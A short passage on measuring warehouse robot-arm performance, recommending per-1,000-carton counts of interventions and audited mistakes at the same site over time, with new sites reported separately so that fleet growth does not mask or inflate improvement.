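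For a warehouse, the most useful record would give the number of interventions and audited mistakes per 1,000 cartons for the same arms at the same site over a year or more. The company should report new sites separately. Otherwise, rapid growth could hide improvement at the old sites, or an easy new site could make the fleet look better than it is.
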